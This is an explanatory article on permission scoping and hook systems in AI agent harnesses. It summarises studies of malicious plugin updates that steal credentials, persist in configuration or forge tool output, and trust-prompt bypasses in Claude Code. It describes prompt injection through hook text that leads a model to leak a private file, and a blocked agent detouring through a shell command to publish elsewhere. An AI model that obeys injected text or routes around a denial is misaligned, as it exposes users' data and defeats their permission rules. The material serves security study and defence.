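# Permission scoping for third-party modules in AI agent systems

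## Agents, add-on modules and the idea of a permission

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model outputs calls to tools, which do things like read a file, run a shell command or send a message. The program carries out these calls and returns the results to the model until the task is complete. Engineers call this program the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness that provides its tools and manages its input.

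Most harnesses also accept modules, pieces of code or text that outsiders write and users add to give an agent new abilities. Permission scoping means trying to limit each module, and the model itself, to the operations its job requires.

The need for permission scoping soon became clear. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works across a user's files, email and online accounts, came out in November 2025. By May 2026 it had more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports marketplaces with over a million add-on skills and cites VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service that documented hundreds of malicious skills in February. Claude Code also has a plugin marketplace. *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026) describes it as relying on implicit trust, with no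 central vetting, no code signing and no sandbox around a running plugin.

### One turn of an agent

A turn is one pass through the loop. (In its glossary Anthropic also uses the word for the model's whole reply to a user, with any number of tool calls inside it.)

Anthropic's documentation of the agent loop uses the example request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The harness builds the model's input from the request, a system prompt with standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run the project's test command, which has no effect on the computer until the harness acts on it. The harness parses the tool call, checks it against its permission rules, and then runs the command, refuses it or asks the user. In this example, the command runs, three tests fail, and the harness appends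 the test output to the conversation, which ends the turn. In the next turn, the model reads two files. It then edits one of them and reruns the tests. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message without a tool call.

Pirch and colleagues write the same procedure as a short algorithm. A message list *M* starts with the system prompt and the user's prompt. At each step, the harness computes *x* = LLM(*M*) and appends *x* to *M*. If *x* is a tool call, the harness runs the tool and appends the result as well. Each model output therefore depends on everything that earlier tools returned. The four OpenClaw-style agents they examined all put trusted and untrusted data into one shared list, and none had a mechanism designed to keep one tool's output from influencing the next tool call.

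The harness checks permissions after the model requests a tool call and before the call runs. In Claude Code, a rule matches a tool's name and a pattern in its arguments. The harness tries deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, and Anthropic specifies that the first matching rule applies. After a denial, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and the agent loop continues.

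### What people add to an agent

Suppose a software team installs a plugin that writes release notes. The plugin contains a skill, a hook and an MCP server, all common types of component.

The skill is a folder of written instructions that the model reads to turn a list of merged changes into notes in the team's house style. According to Anthropic's plugin guide, Claude Code includes the skill's name and description in the model's input on every turn and adds the full text only when a task calls for it. Pirch and colleagues explain that the harness generally cannot execute a skill, and that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. They call it a common misconception that a skill is a small program with a fixed sequence of steps. However, a skill may bundle scripts, which run like any other program.

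The hook tidies test output after each tool call, so that the model gets a short list of failures instead of several pages of log. The harness runs hooks at fixed events, and their code runs outside the model's input, so the model doesn't control whether a hook runs. A hook can also return text for the model to read. Claude Code inserts this text into the conversation as a "system reminder". According to Anthropic, the user's standing project instructions also reach the model this way, so text from a third party's hook can arrive by the same channel as the user's own rules.

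The MCP server posts the finished notes to the team's issue tracker. An MCP server offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. It belongs on both sides of the division because the harness connects to it and passes on tool calls, while the model reads the tools' names, descriptions and results. In the version of the protocol published in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each call is an independent request containing the tool's name and arguments. Under the project's specification, harnesses are to obtain the user's consent before any tool runs, and to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The project acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce these rules, so enforcement is left to whoever builds the harness. Anthropic reviews connectors (MCP servers that users add to their Claude accounts) against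 listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it does not audit any MCP server for security, so a listing is only weak evidence that a server is safe.

The plugin only packages the three parts so that they can be installed together. Once a user enables it, it is part of every session, including those that don't need release notes, and its hook runs on every matching event. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, divides extensions in nearly the same way and adds subagents, which are agents that do delegated work.

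The release-notes plugin needs to read one repository and contact one host, the issue tracker's. The hook needs less access, since the harness can pass it the test output and receive a shorter version. By default, the plugin gets far broader access than it needs. Anthropic warns, "What the plugin runs, it runs as you," so the hook can open any file the developer can open and contact any host the developer's machine can reach.

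### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

The vocabulary for that gap is about fifty years old. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read as contrasted with permission to write. A scope is then a set of permissions on named resources: read the files in this repository, open connections to this host. (Plugin documentation sometimes uses "scope" for the set of users or projects in which a plugin is active, which is a different thing.)

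Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. The principle also narrows the search for a cause when something goes wrong. If a password leaks, an investigator can rule out any add-on module that never had access to passwords.

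Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder regard it as the primary underpinning of a protection system, and conclude from it that the system must have a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. This requirement is hard to meet in an agent. If the model asks to read a file because of a sentence that a hook returned two turns earlier, the harness receives a request from the model, and nothing in the request identifies the hook.

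Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend that a system deny access by default and list what it permits. They reason that a mistake in a list of permitted things tends to block something legitimate, so somebody complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things tends to let something through and may go unnoticed. This favours naming the one host the release-notes plugin may contact over listing the hosts it may not. They offer all of these principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and agent designers will sometimes have good reasons to depart from them.

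A program that has only the authority it needs can still use it on behalf of the wrong party, so least privilege is not enough on its own. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, a compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler was allowed to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

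The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each name a resource and authorize its use. The compiler would write its statistics with the company's token and its debugging output with a token from the user. A user without a token for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

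A language model in an agent looks much like that compiler. It acts with the user's authority over files and commands while it reads text from modules, web pages and tool results. It is less clear that capabilities would protect it, because the compiler's programmers could state which authority they meant to use for each write, and nobody does this for a model. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) gave the first formal definition of a program's freedom from such attacks. It related this to information-flow integrity, which is roughly the requirement that untrusted inputs should not influence trusted actions. A shared message list makes that requirement hard to meet, since any entry may influence any later call.

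### The comparison with phone apps

Phones brought permissions to ordinary users. An app on Android or iOS declares the permissions it wants, the user grants or denies them, and the operating system enforces the decision. A weather app without access to the user's contacts should be unable to read them, whatever its code attempts. Pirch and colleagues recommend something similar for agents. A skill would declare what it needs, the user would approve it, and the harness would check each tool call. A weather skill, for example, would have no access to private email. One of their four agents, IronClaw, has a coarse version of this system with four permissions, but they found finer control uncommon.

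The comparison works best for a hook or a local MCP server, because each can run as its own process and an operating system can restrict a process. It works worst for a skill, which has no process of its own. If a harness grants the release-notes skill read access to one repository, it can enforce that limit only by restricting the model, which is also serving the user and reading everything else in the message list. A phone's operating system, by contrast, can tell which app made a request.

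Pirch and colleagues propose treating the model the way an operating system treats a user who might fall for a phishing email. In their analogy, the harness is the kernel (the part of an operating system that controls access to resources), and tools are the calls a program makes to it. They want the limits to hold even when an attacker fully controls the model's output. That seems the right goal, but many current agents are far from it. The model's interface, tool execution, memory and file access often share one level of trust, with no stronger layer underneath. Pirch and colleagues exclude coding agents, arguing that these have more tightly controlled environments and privilege boundaries. That looks generous for third-party plugins, since Kapner finds that installing one gives its code full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables.

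### How a limit can fail

The most familiar failure is module code that misbehaves. Besides shortening logs, the tidying hook might read the developer's cloud credentials and send them to a stranger's server. Rules about the model's tool calls do not apply, because the hook runs without the model and makes no tool call. Preventing this requires what Saltzer and Schroeder called confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. Operating systems have well-tested ways of approximating confinement.

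Even in a perfect sandbox, where it can only receive test output and return text, that hook could still steer the model through that text. The tidied output might claim that company policy requires the release notes to include the contents of a private configuration file. The model has permission to read the file, and the MCP server has permission to post to the tracker. If the model complies, the file becomes public even though every permission check passes. This is prompt injection, text in a model's input that makes it follow someone other than its user or developer, and it puts the model in the position of Hardy's compiler. Skills are even harder to police for prompt injection, because their legitimate purpose is to instruct the model.

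A limit can also fail when no module is hostile. Suppose the team forbids the agent to publish anything outside the issue tracker, and the tracker rejects the notes because of a formatting error. The model then tries to publish them elsewhere, the harness blocks the call, and the model receives a rejection message. Anthropic writes that the model in that situation "typically attempts a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed". The different approach may be to correct the formatting, or to run a shell command that uploads the notes to another service. Injected text can push a model towards the upload, but a model may also try it on its own to finish the job.

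Such detours exist because rules often name tools rather than the files or network connections that need protection. A shell command can print a file that the file-reading tool may not open. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Pirch and colleagues point out that an attacker who finds one network channel restricted can choose another. Zhu and colleagues conclude that permissions wrapped around individual tools are not enough for an agent that works out its path as it goes, and they build authorization checkpoints into the harness. This helps with every action that passes through the harness as a tool call. It helps less with a script that the model writes and then starts with a single approved command, because the script opens its own files and connections, which only a boundary beneath the harness can check.

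## How modules act before model calls and after tool calls

Most hook points in a harness come either just before the model receives its next input, when a module may add text, or around a tool call, when it may inspect the arguments, stop the call or comment on the result. What a module can do at each point, and with whose authority, varies considerably between products. Anthropic documents Claude Code's system in enough detail to follow one tool call from start to finish.

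### One tool call, step by step

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 events at which Claude Code can run hooks. `SessionStart` fires when a session begins or resumes, and `UserPromptSubmit` fires when the user submits a prompt, before the model processes it. `PreToolUse` fires before a tool call runs, `PostToolUse` fires after a call succeeds, and `PostToolUseFailure` fires after a call fails.

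Anthropic's worked example is a hook that stops destructive shell commands. The model issues a `Bash` call to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. The harness fires `PreToolUse` and compares the tool's name, `Bash`, with the hook's matcher, a filter on tool names. The matcher is also `Bash`, so the harness checks the hook's optional `if` condition, which covers the arguments as well. The condition here is `Bash(rm *)`, which matches any shell command that begins with `rm`, so the harness starts the hook's script. If the command had been `npm test`, the harness would have skipped the script.

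The script receives the tool's name and full arguments as a JSON object (JSON is a standard text format for structured data). It finds `rm -rf` in the command and prints another JSON object containing the decision "deny" and a reason. The harness cancels the call and shows the model the reason.

For a milder command such as `rm file.txt`, the script would finish without printing anything. An empty output means the hook has no decision to report, so the harness applies its normal permission rules, which may still refuse the call or ask the user.

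### What the filters miss

Matchers are easy to get wrong. If a matcher contains only letters, digits and a few separators, Claude Code compares it with the whole tool name. Any other character turns it into a pattern that can match anywhere in the name, so `Edit.*` also matches `NotebookEdit`. To cover every tool from an MCP server called `memory`, a user must write `mcp__memory__.*`, because `mcp__memory` is treated as an exact name, and no tool has that name. If the server is inside a plugin, its tool names also include the plugin's name, so a matcher written for the server's name alone doesn't match them. With either of these last two mistakes, a guard hook never runs, even though its entry in the settings file looks correct.

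Even a correct matcher selects calls by tool name, so it has the same weakness as tool-based permission rules. A hook on `Edit|Write` runs when the model uses the file-editing tools but misses files that the model changes through the shell. For compliance logging, Anthropic suggests adding a hook that scans the project's files once per turn. The Monitor tool also starts shell commands, to watch their output. In recent versions, a `PreToolUse` hook with a `Bash` matcher runs for these commands too, but a `PostToolUse` hook with the same matcher does not.

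The `if` condition is more thorough. It checks each part of a compound command, so `Bash(git *)` matches `npm test && git push`, and it also checks nested commands. When Claude Code can't determine what a shell command will run, it runs the hook anyway. This is the right default because the script can then inspect the full text. But Anthropic calls the filter best-effort and tells users to rely on the permission system for a hard allow or deny.

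### Five kinds of handler

A hook's handler carries out its action. A command handler is a program that Claude Code starts as a separate process on the user's machine. According to Anthropic, the process inherits Claude Code's environment variables, except for some telemetry settings and any others that an optional scrubbing setting removes. Developers often keep cloud keys in environment variables, so a hook that needs only a test log may also receive those keys.

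An HTTP handler sends the event to a web address and reads the decision from the reply. The code that makes the decision runs on someone else's server with that server's privileges. It has no access to the user's files, but the server's operator receives everything in the event, including the full text of a shell command. Claude Code puts an environment variable in the request's headers only if the hook's configuration lists that variable.

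The other handlers use features the agent already has. An MCP tool handler calls a tool on a configured MCP server and treats the tool's text output as if a script had printed it. A prompt handler sends the question to a Claude model, which answers once without using tools. An agent handler, which Anthropic still labels experimental, starts a subagent that can read and search files before it decides.

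None of these suits the release-notes hook well. A command handler keeps the log on the machine but can open any file the developer can. An HTTP handler can't open files, but it sends every log to an outside server. A sandboxed command handler would suit the hook better, but the user or the plugin's author has to build the sandbox.

### Parallel runs and merged settings

When several hooks match an event, Claude Code runs them in parallel, with prompt and agent handlers capped at 12 at a time, and combines their answers after all of them finish. In Anthropic's example, a logging hook and a guard hook both match `rm -rf /tmp/build`. The guard denies the call, but the logging hook still writes its entry. Anthropic therefore warns users not to rely on one hook's denial to prevent another hook's side effects. It also follows that a company's guard hook can't keep a command secret from a plugin's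 hook, because both receive the text when the event fires.

User, project and administrator settings and every enabled plugin can also each add hooks, and none of them replaces the others. Claude Code runs a handler once if it appears in several settings files, but it runs a copy from a plugin or skill separately.

Skills can also define hooks in their headers, so they can do more than supply text. Anthropic specifies that Claude Code registers these hooks when the user or the model invokes the skill and keeps running them for the rest of the session. The release-notes skill, used for one minute, could therefore leave code running on every tool call until the developer closes the session.

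A user can list all active hooks and see where each comes from with the `/hooks` command. A setting disables all hooks at once, but a user can't disable a single hook without removing it from the configuration. A project's settings file can also override the user's choice and turn hooks back on.

### How a hook's answer ranks against permission rules

A `PreToolUse` hook can return one of four decisions. "Deny" cancels the call, "ask" shows the user a permission prompt, and "allow" skips the prompt. "Defer" works only when Claude Code runs without an interactive user. It pauses the call so that a surrounding program can collect input and resume later. If hooks return different decisions, the most restrictive one applies, in the order deny, defer, ask, allow.

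At this hook point, third-party code can tighten the user's rules but not loosen them. A hook's "deny" cancels a call that the rules would have permitted. Anthropic specifies that deny and ask rules, including an organisation's deny lists, still apply after a hook's "allow".

`PermissionRequest` fires when Claude Code is about to ask the user for permission, and a hook that returns "allow" approves the request on the user's behalf. Anthropic's example approves only the harmless prompt that appears when the model finishes a plan. Anthropic warns that a hook with an empty matcher would approve every tool permission prompt, including those for file writes and shell commands. The hook can also switch the session to a more permissive mode, including one that bypasses permission prompts if the user started the session with that option available.

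An ask rule still triggers a prompt when one hook returns "allow", but another hook in the same plugin can answer that prompt. A user who wants to keep a plugin from performing an operation should write a deny rule, at least where the plugin works through tool calls.

### Text that reaches the model

Hooks can change what the model reads without making a decision about a tool call. On `SessionStart` and `UserPromptSubmit`, Claude Code adds a command hook's plain-text output to the model's context. Other events accept text in an `additionalContext` field. When several hooks supply such text, the harness passes all of it on together, with no equivalent of the "most restrictive answer" rule.

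Anthropic's own security-guidance plugin, for example, scans each file the model edits for risky patterns in the new content, such as code that runs arbitrary strings. According to Anthropic, it then appends a warning to the model's context for the next step, once per pattern per file in each session. The edit has already happened by then, so the plugin relies on the model to fix it.

A module can also add text when the conversation grows too long and the harness compacts it, replacing it with a summary. The harness uses whatever a `PreCompact` hook prints as instructions for writing that summary, so a module can influence which earlier facts remain in the model's context. A user would struggle to notice this because the summary need not mention the hook.

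A `PreToolUse` hook has the stronger power of changing a tool call. It can return new arguments in the `updatedInput` field, which replace the ones the model wrote. A `PostToolUse` hook can't prevent a call because it runs after the tool has run. If it exits with a blocking error, the model sees only the error message.

### When a hook fails

Every program returns a number, its exit code, when it finishes. Claude Code treats 0 as success and 2 as an instruction to block the action. Most other failures let the action continue, including exit code 1, the usual Unix code for an error. So a policy script that crashes will usually let through the call it was supposed to check.

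Since version 2.1.295, users can change this by setting `onFailure` to "block" on a command or HTTP handler. The table applies Anthropic's rules to a `PreToolUse` command hook. "Continues" means the call goes on to the normal permission rules.

| What the hook does | Default result | With `onFailure` set to "block" |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Exits 0 and prints nothing | Continues | Continues |
| Exits 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
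| Exits 1 and prints nothing | Continues | Blocked |
| Can't start, for example because its path has a typo | Continues | Blocked |
| Runs past its time limit (ten minutes by default) | Continues | Blocked |
| Exits 0 and prints broken JSON | Continues | Blocked |
| Exits 0 and prints a line of ordinary text before a JSON "deny" | Continues | Continues |

The problem in the last row is the worst because a leftover debugging line can disable a guard without producing an error. Claude Code reads the output as JSON only if it is a single object with nothing but whitespace around it. If a script prints "Checking command" and then a valid denial, the harness treats all of it as plain text, which does not count as a failure.

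Letting the action continue when a hook fails is a reasonable default for formatters and loggers, since a broken formatter should not stop work. For a hook that enforces a policy, this default contradicts Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny by default. Claude Code does block the call in a few unusual cases. If a script prints "allow" but leaves a background process holding its output open, the harness blocks the call. On Windows machines without Git Bash, a failed `PreToolUse` hook can also block the call, so the same plugin may behave differently on different machines.

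### Hooks inside Claude Code's own process

A command hook runs in a separate process and exchanges text with the harness. Claude Code now also accepts hooks written as JavaScript functions, which it calls inside its own process. Anthropic calls a plugin with such functions a mod. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Function Hooks* dates the public proposal, by the Anthropic engineer Alice Poteat, to 3 September 2026, when the code was still behind a flag. The feature has since shipped, and according to claude.nagdy.me, an independent tutorial site, version 2.1.287 was the first to support mods and they are on by default.

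The tutorial shows how a function wraps an event. The harness gives the function the event and a second function, `next`, which carries out the usual behaviour. A mod that only counts tool calls adds one to its counter and calls `next` with the event unchanged. Another mod could pass `next` an altered event, or return its own answer without calling `next`, in which case the tool never runs and the model receives the mod's answer. Mods can also send a single request to a different model, start subagents and redraw parts of the interface.

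The `tool.check` event occurs when Claude Code decides whether a tool call may run. The event can carry a flag marking the call as read-only, but the tool itself supplies that flag, and the tools for fetching web pages and launching subagents both report themselves as read-only. The tutorial therefore advises mod authors not to approve a call based on the flag alone.

According to claude.nagdy.me, a mod can never touch the permission prompt, but it can approve tool calls on the user's behalf. This most likely means that a mod can't alter a prompt that appears, though it can approve a call so that no prompt appears. Protecting the prompt is useful because it stops a mod from making a dangerous request look harmless, but it does little for a user who never sees the request.

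The tutorial also explains that a mod reads files, opens network connections and calls models through a dedicated programming interface. This lets a validation command list the mod's calls before anyone loads it. But mods have the user's full permissions and no sandbox, so the list helps reviewers but doesn't restrict what a mod can do.

By default, a command hook also has the user's permissions, so moving it into the harness's process does not immediately let it read more files. The move does remove one way to restrict the hook, because an operating system can confine a child process separately from its parent but can't easily confine one function within a program. Anyone who wants to cut off a mod's network access therefore has to cut off Claude Code's too.

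### Other agents

Several other agents routinely run third-party code inside their own process. Pi's *Extensions* describes modules that run within the Pi agent and can inspect prompts, tool calls, files, credentials and session history. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, loads Python files into its gateway, a long-running process. Nous Research states that these files have the same access as the gateway, including access to loaded credentials. Letta Code also calls its add-ons "mods", but its system is separate from Claude Code's. Letta notes that the tools in a Letta mod can reach anything the local process can.

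OpenClaw gives plugins unusually direct control over the model's input. According to its list of hooks, `before_prompt_build` lets a plugin add text to the system prompt, and `before_agent_run` lets it read the final prompt and the session's messages and block the run. The `before_agent_reply` hook lets a plugin replace the model's turn with its own reply or no reply.

| Agent and hook point | What a module can read | What it can rewrite or block | Where it runs |
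| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, before a tool call | Tool name and arguments | Rewrites arguments, adds text, blocks the call | Child process or remote service, depending on the handler |
| Claude Code, after a tool call | The call that ran | Adds text for the model; too late to block the call | Child process or remote service, depending on the handler |
| Claude Code mod, around a tool call | The call | Rewrites it or answers in the tool's place | Claude Code's process |
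| OpenClaw, before a model call | Final prompt and session messages | Adds to the system prompt, blocks the run, supplies its own reply | Functions that OpenClaw's hook runner calls |
| Hermes event hooks | Loaded credentials, tools and plugin state | Whatever code in the gateway can alter or stop | Gateway's process |
| Pi extensions | Prompts, tool calls, files, credentials and session history | Modifies the model's context, protects paths, asks before dangerous commands | Pi's process |
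| Letta Code mods | Anything the local process can reach | Allows, asks about or denies a tool call; restores context after compaction | Local process |

The agents also differ in how they order hooks. OpenClaw runs handlers one after another, highest priority first. If a handler has a time budget and exceeds it, OpenClaw specifies that the runner aborts it and moves on to the next. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts all matching command hooks at the same time, so one hook cannot stop another from starting, as OpenAI points out. Running hooks in order would in principle let a guard act before an untrusted module receives anything, but only if the guard has the higher priority.

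The events a module receives can also depend on where the agent runs. Letta lets a mod add rules that allow, ask about or deny a tool call before it runs, and it fires events when a model call starts and ends. According to Letta, these model-call events don't fire in the local process for agents it hosts in the cloud, because the model runs on Letta's servers. A monitoring mod that depends on those events would therefore miss the model calls.

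### What counts as consent

Users must opt in to all this code in some way, and Hermes has the loosest rule. A hook consists of two files, a manifest and a Python handler, and Nous Research writes, "Dropping the two files into the directory is the opt-in." Hermes does not prompt the user on first use, and its safe mode does not skip these hooks. The handler's top-level code runs as soon as Hermes loads the file, before any event occurs.

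Nous Research defends the rule by pointing out that anyone who can write to that part of the user's profile can already run code there through other configuration files. That is a fair argument about human intruders, who would gain nothing new from the hooks directory, but it is less reassuring for an agent. If the model has a tool that can write to the profile, a web page could mislead the model into installing a hook, and under Hermes's rule the installed file would count as the user's consent. A prompt on first use would at least require a person to approve the hook before it runs.

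Agents differ in the approval they require before hooks run. OpenClaw finds hooks in a workspace automatically but keeps them off until the user enables them. OpenAI's Codex requires someone to review and trust a command hook before it runs, unless an administrator manages the hook. In Claude Code, enabling a plugin also enables its hooks. Kapner (2026), writing for Red Hat, objects that one installation then replaces a chain of later decisions. A skill can invoke a command that calls a script, and the script can contact an MCP server, without the user agreeing to any of these steps individually.

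### Building the release-notes hook

The tidying hook could run after each test command, with a matcher for `Bash` and an `if` condition for the project's test command. It should probably register for both `PostToolUse` and `PostToolUseFailure`, because the hook is meant for failing tests, and a test run that ends in an error may count as a failed call.

If the hook only adds a summary after the call, the full log stays in the message list and the model receives both. To keep the log out, the hook has to change the command or its result. It can run before the call and use `updatedInput` to send the test output through a filter, but then its author needs permission to rewrite shell commands just to shorten some text. A mod can instead answer the tool call itself, but then the author's code runs inside Claude Code with all of the developer's permissions.

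The default error behaviour suits this hook because if the filter breaks after the tests have run, the model just gets a long log. The developer can also check that the hook never returns "allow" and has no `PermissionRequest` handler, since it needs neither to shorten a log. But these checks cover only what the hook returns to the harness and don't limit what its process can do with the developer's files and network.

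## What a malicious hook can do, and what review misses

In *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (September 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested how much harm a malicious hook can do in seven agents. They used a program called HookPry to turn one description of an attack into a working hook for each harness.

### An update that adds a hook

The attacker in the study first publishes a harmless plugin. Suppose version 1.0 of the release-notes plugin works as described, and the team reviews and installs it. Version 1.1 keeps the name and description but adds a command that runs at the start of every session. The harness treats version 1.1 as the plugin the team already trusts, so it runs the new command. Li and colleagues demonstrated this in Claude Code with a test plugin. An update added three hooks, and Claude Code loaded them without notifying the user or asking for approval.

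This attacker controls only the plugin's description, version numbers and hook configuration. Li and colleagues rule out access to the victim's machine, injected prompts, software bugs and sandbox escapes. The attacker also can't trigger events or force anyone to install the plugin. The attacks need no flaw in the harness's code, because a harness is supposed to run an accepted plugin's hooks.

HookPry first tunes the plugin's name and description so that people searching a marketplace are likely to find it. It adds the harmful behaviour only in a later version, and runs it at a point in the session where the harness grants wide privileges with little checking. It then converts the attack into the event names and configuration format of each harness.

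### Results from 1,000 runs

Li and colleagues wrote 40 attack cases with ten kinds of goal, including stealing credentials, hijacking computing power, altering source code and spreading to neighbouring projects. They ran every case on 25 combinations of a harness and a backend (the model or model service behind it), for a total of 1,000 runs. They counted a run as a success only if checks outside the agent confirmed the complete effect.

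The attack succeeded in 770 of 1,000 runs, partly succeeded in 34, and failed in 196. No harness explicitly intercepted a hook in any run.

| Harness | Success, all cases | Standard deviation between backends, in percentage points | Success, command and control | Success, persistence |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Hermes | 92.5% | 7.1 | 66.7% | 91.7% |
| WorkBuddy | 90.8% | 9.4 | 66.7% | 100.0% |
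| OpenCode | 90.6% | 4.5 | 62.5% | 100.0% |
| OpenClaw | 81.9% | 1.1 | 50.0% | 6.2% |
| OpenHarness | 71.7% | 9.6 | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Codex | 65.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 2.5 | 12.5% | 6.2% |

The choice of model made almost no difference in Codex, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Because the harness runs the hooks, a more cautious model gives no extra protection once an event has fired. The model can still affect whether the event happens, since a hook tied to a tool runs only if the model calls that tool. Li and colleagues attribute the larger differences in OpenHarness, WorkBuddy and Hermes to this. In OpenHarness, success ranged from 62.5% with GitHub Copilot to 85.0% with Kimi-K2.6.

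Two goals were harder to achieve than the rest. Command and control, in which the hook takes instructions from a remote server, succeeded in 41.7% of runs on average across harnesses. Persistence, in which the attack copies itself into configuration so that it keeps running, averaged 55.3%. Command and control needs a working network connection, and persistence needs changes to files that last. Li and colleagues report that network rules, file-system rules and isolation often interfered. Persistence nearly always worked in four harnesses and almost never in the other three. In Codex, the persistence steps never started. In Claude Code, 62.5% of them started, but only one run in 16 achieved the full effect.

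A developer's secrets are still at risk on Claude Code, despite its low overall figure. Hooks stole credentials in 60.7% of the relevant runs there and other data in 87.5%. Privilege escalation, which in this study means changing the configuration that the harness enforces, also succeeded in 87.5%. A deny rule that overrides a hook's answer gives little protection if the hook's process can edit the file containing the rule.

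Most of these category figures come from 12 to 16 runs each, so they are rough. Some are also hard to reconcile. Li and colleagues report that resource hijacking succeeded in every run on Claude Code, but that only 87.5% of its steps started. The 65.0% for Codex presumably describes hooks that had already passed its trust review.

All the runs used temporary environments with synthetic files and credentials. Li and colleagues assume that the user has installed the plugin and accepted the update, and they did not measure how often either happens. The 77.0% is therefore the chance of harm once the user has accepted a malicious update. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the makers of all seven harnesses and were still waiting for replies when they published.

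### Effects on the computer and effects on the model

Li and colleagues describe two cases. In the first, a plugin offers automated security audits and registers a hook that runs before tool calls. When the user asks for an audit, the hook copies anything that looks like a password or access key from the environment variables into a file. The plugin returns a normal audit report. The model never receives the hook's command or its output, so neither the model's training nor a filter on its input can catch the theft.

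In the second case, the hook changes what the model reads. The user asks for a security check of some source code, and the scanning tool correctly reports hard-coded passwords and a way for outsiders to run code. The hook replaces this report with one that lists no vulnerabilities. The model reasons correctly from the false report and tells the user that the code is safe. Attacks that alter a tool's output succeeded in 71.4% of runs on average, ranging from 33.3% on Claude Code to 100% on OpenClaw.

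The release-notes hook could do the same damage by shortening a log of three failing tests to "all tests passed". A harness can't simply forbid such changes, because rewriting test output is the hook's job. Li and colleagues suggest that harnesses keep the original output and record what changed it, which would at least let someone discover the substitution afterwards.

### When the model has to carry out the attack

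Li and colleagues also compared hooks that act directly with hooks that only give the model text, using 50 targets from MCPTox, a benchmark of MCP servers whose tool descriptions contain hidden instructions. For each target, they built one hook that performed the harmful action itself and another that only passed the malicious description to the model, which then had to call a tool to cause the harm. All these runs used Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

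The direct hooks succeeded on 46 of the 50 targets (92.0%, 95% confidence interval 81.2% to 96.8%), and the hooks that relied on the model succeeded on 28 (56.0%, 42.3% to 68.8%). The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 92.0% is not comparable to Claude Code's 52.5% in the main experiment, which used different cases and models.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's role in the attack, which seems only partly right. Hooks that relied on the model failed 22 times, but in 12 of those cases the hook never started, so the model had nothing to refuse. In the 38 runs where the hook did start, the attack succeeded 28 times, or about 74%. For this one model, at least, needing its cooperation hindered the attack only modestly.

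### Asking again when the hooks change

An obvious remedy is for the harness to ask for approval whenever an update adds or changes a hook. Li and colleagues considered this in an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. They supposed that new hooks no longer inherited the plugin's existing approval, and attack success fell from the 92.0% baseline to zero.

They call this a structural result, meaning it follows from how they defined the variant. If a harness refuses to load a hook that nobody has approved, the hook can't run, and no experiment is needed to show that. The result confirms that the attack depends on inherited approval, but it doesn't measure how many users would approve the new hook if prompted. In the same comparison, the 75.6% figure for a version without the tuned plugin description is also an estimate.

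Such a rule would miss some changes if the harness compared only the hook's configuration. The configuration often just names a script, and an update can replace the script without changing the configuration. Li and colleagues recommend that harnesses authorise each changed hook separately and tie the plugin's signature to the files that the hook runs. For the release-notes plugin, the prompt could then show that version 1.1 adds a command at the start of each session, and the team could ask why a tool for writing notes needs one.

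A prompt also has to describe what it authorises and appear before the code runs. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), written for the security company Check Point, disclosed in February that Claude Code had problems with both in 2025. The paper concerned settings files in a project's repository. Anyone who can add code to the repository can edit these files, and everyone who downloads the project gets them.

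The researchers put a harmless hook in such a file, set to open the calculator when a session started. Claude Code showed a general prompt asking whether they trusted the folder, which mentioned running files "with your permission". They clicked yes, expecting a second prompt for the hook, but the calculator opened immediately. They then tested MCP servers. Anthropic had by then added a clearer warning about the commands that start these servers, but the repository's settings could approve the servers in advance. With that approval in place, the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt before anyone could answer it.

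The third flaw exposed the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying customer to Anthropic. A project setting could redirect Claude Code's traffic to a different server, and Claude Code sent requests containing the key before the user decided whether to trust the project. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could also give access to files a whole team had stored with Anthropic.

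Anthropic fixed all three between August and December 2025, before the disclosure. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it starts MCP servers or sends any request. For hooks, Anthropic strengthened the warning shown when someone opens a project with untrusted settings, but one answer still covered every hook in the project. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, claims that the trust dialog later got worse again, so that a downloaded repository could run code outside any sandbox after one keypress. It also claims that no keypress was needed on automated build machines.

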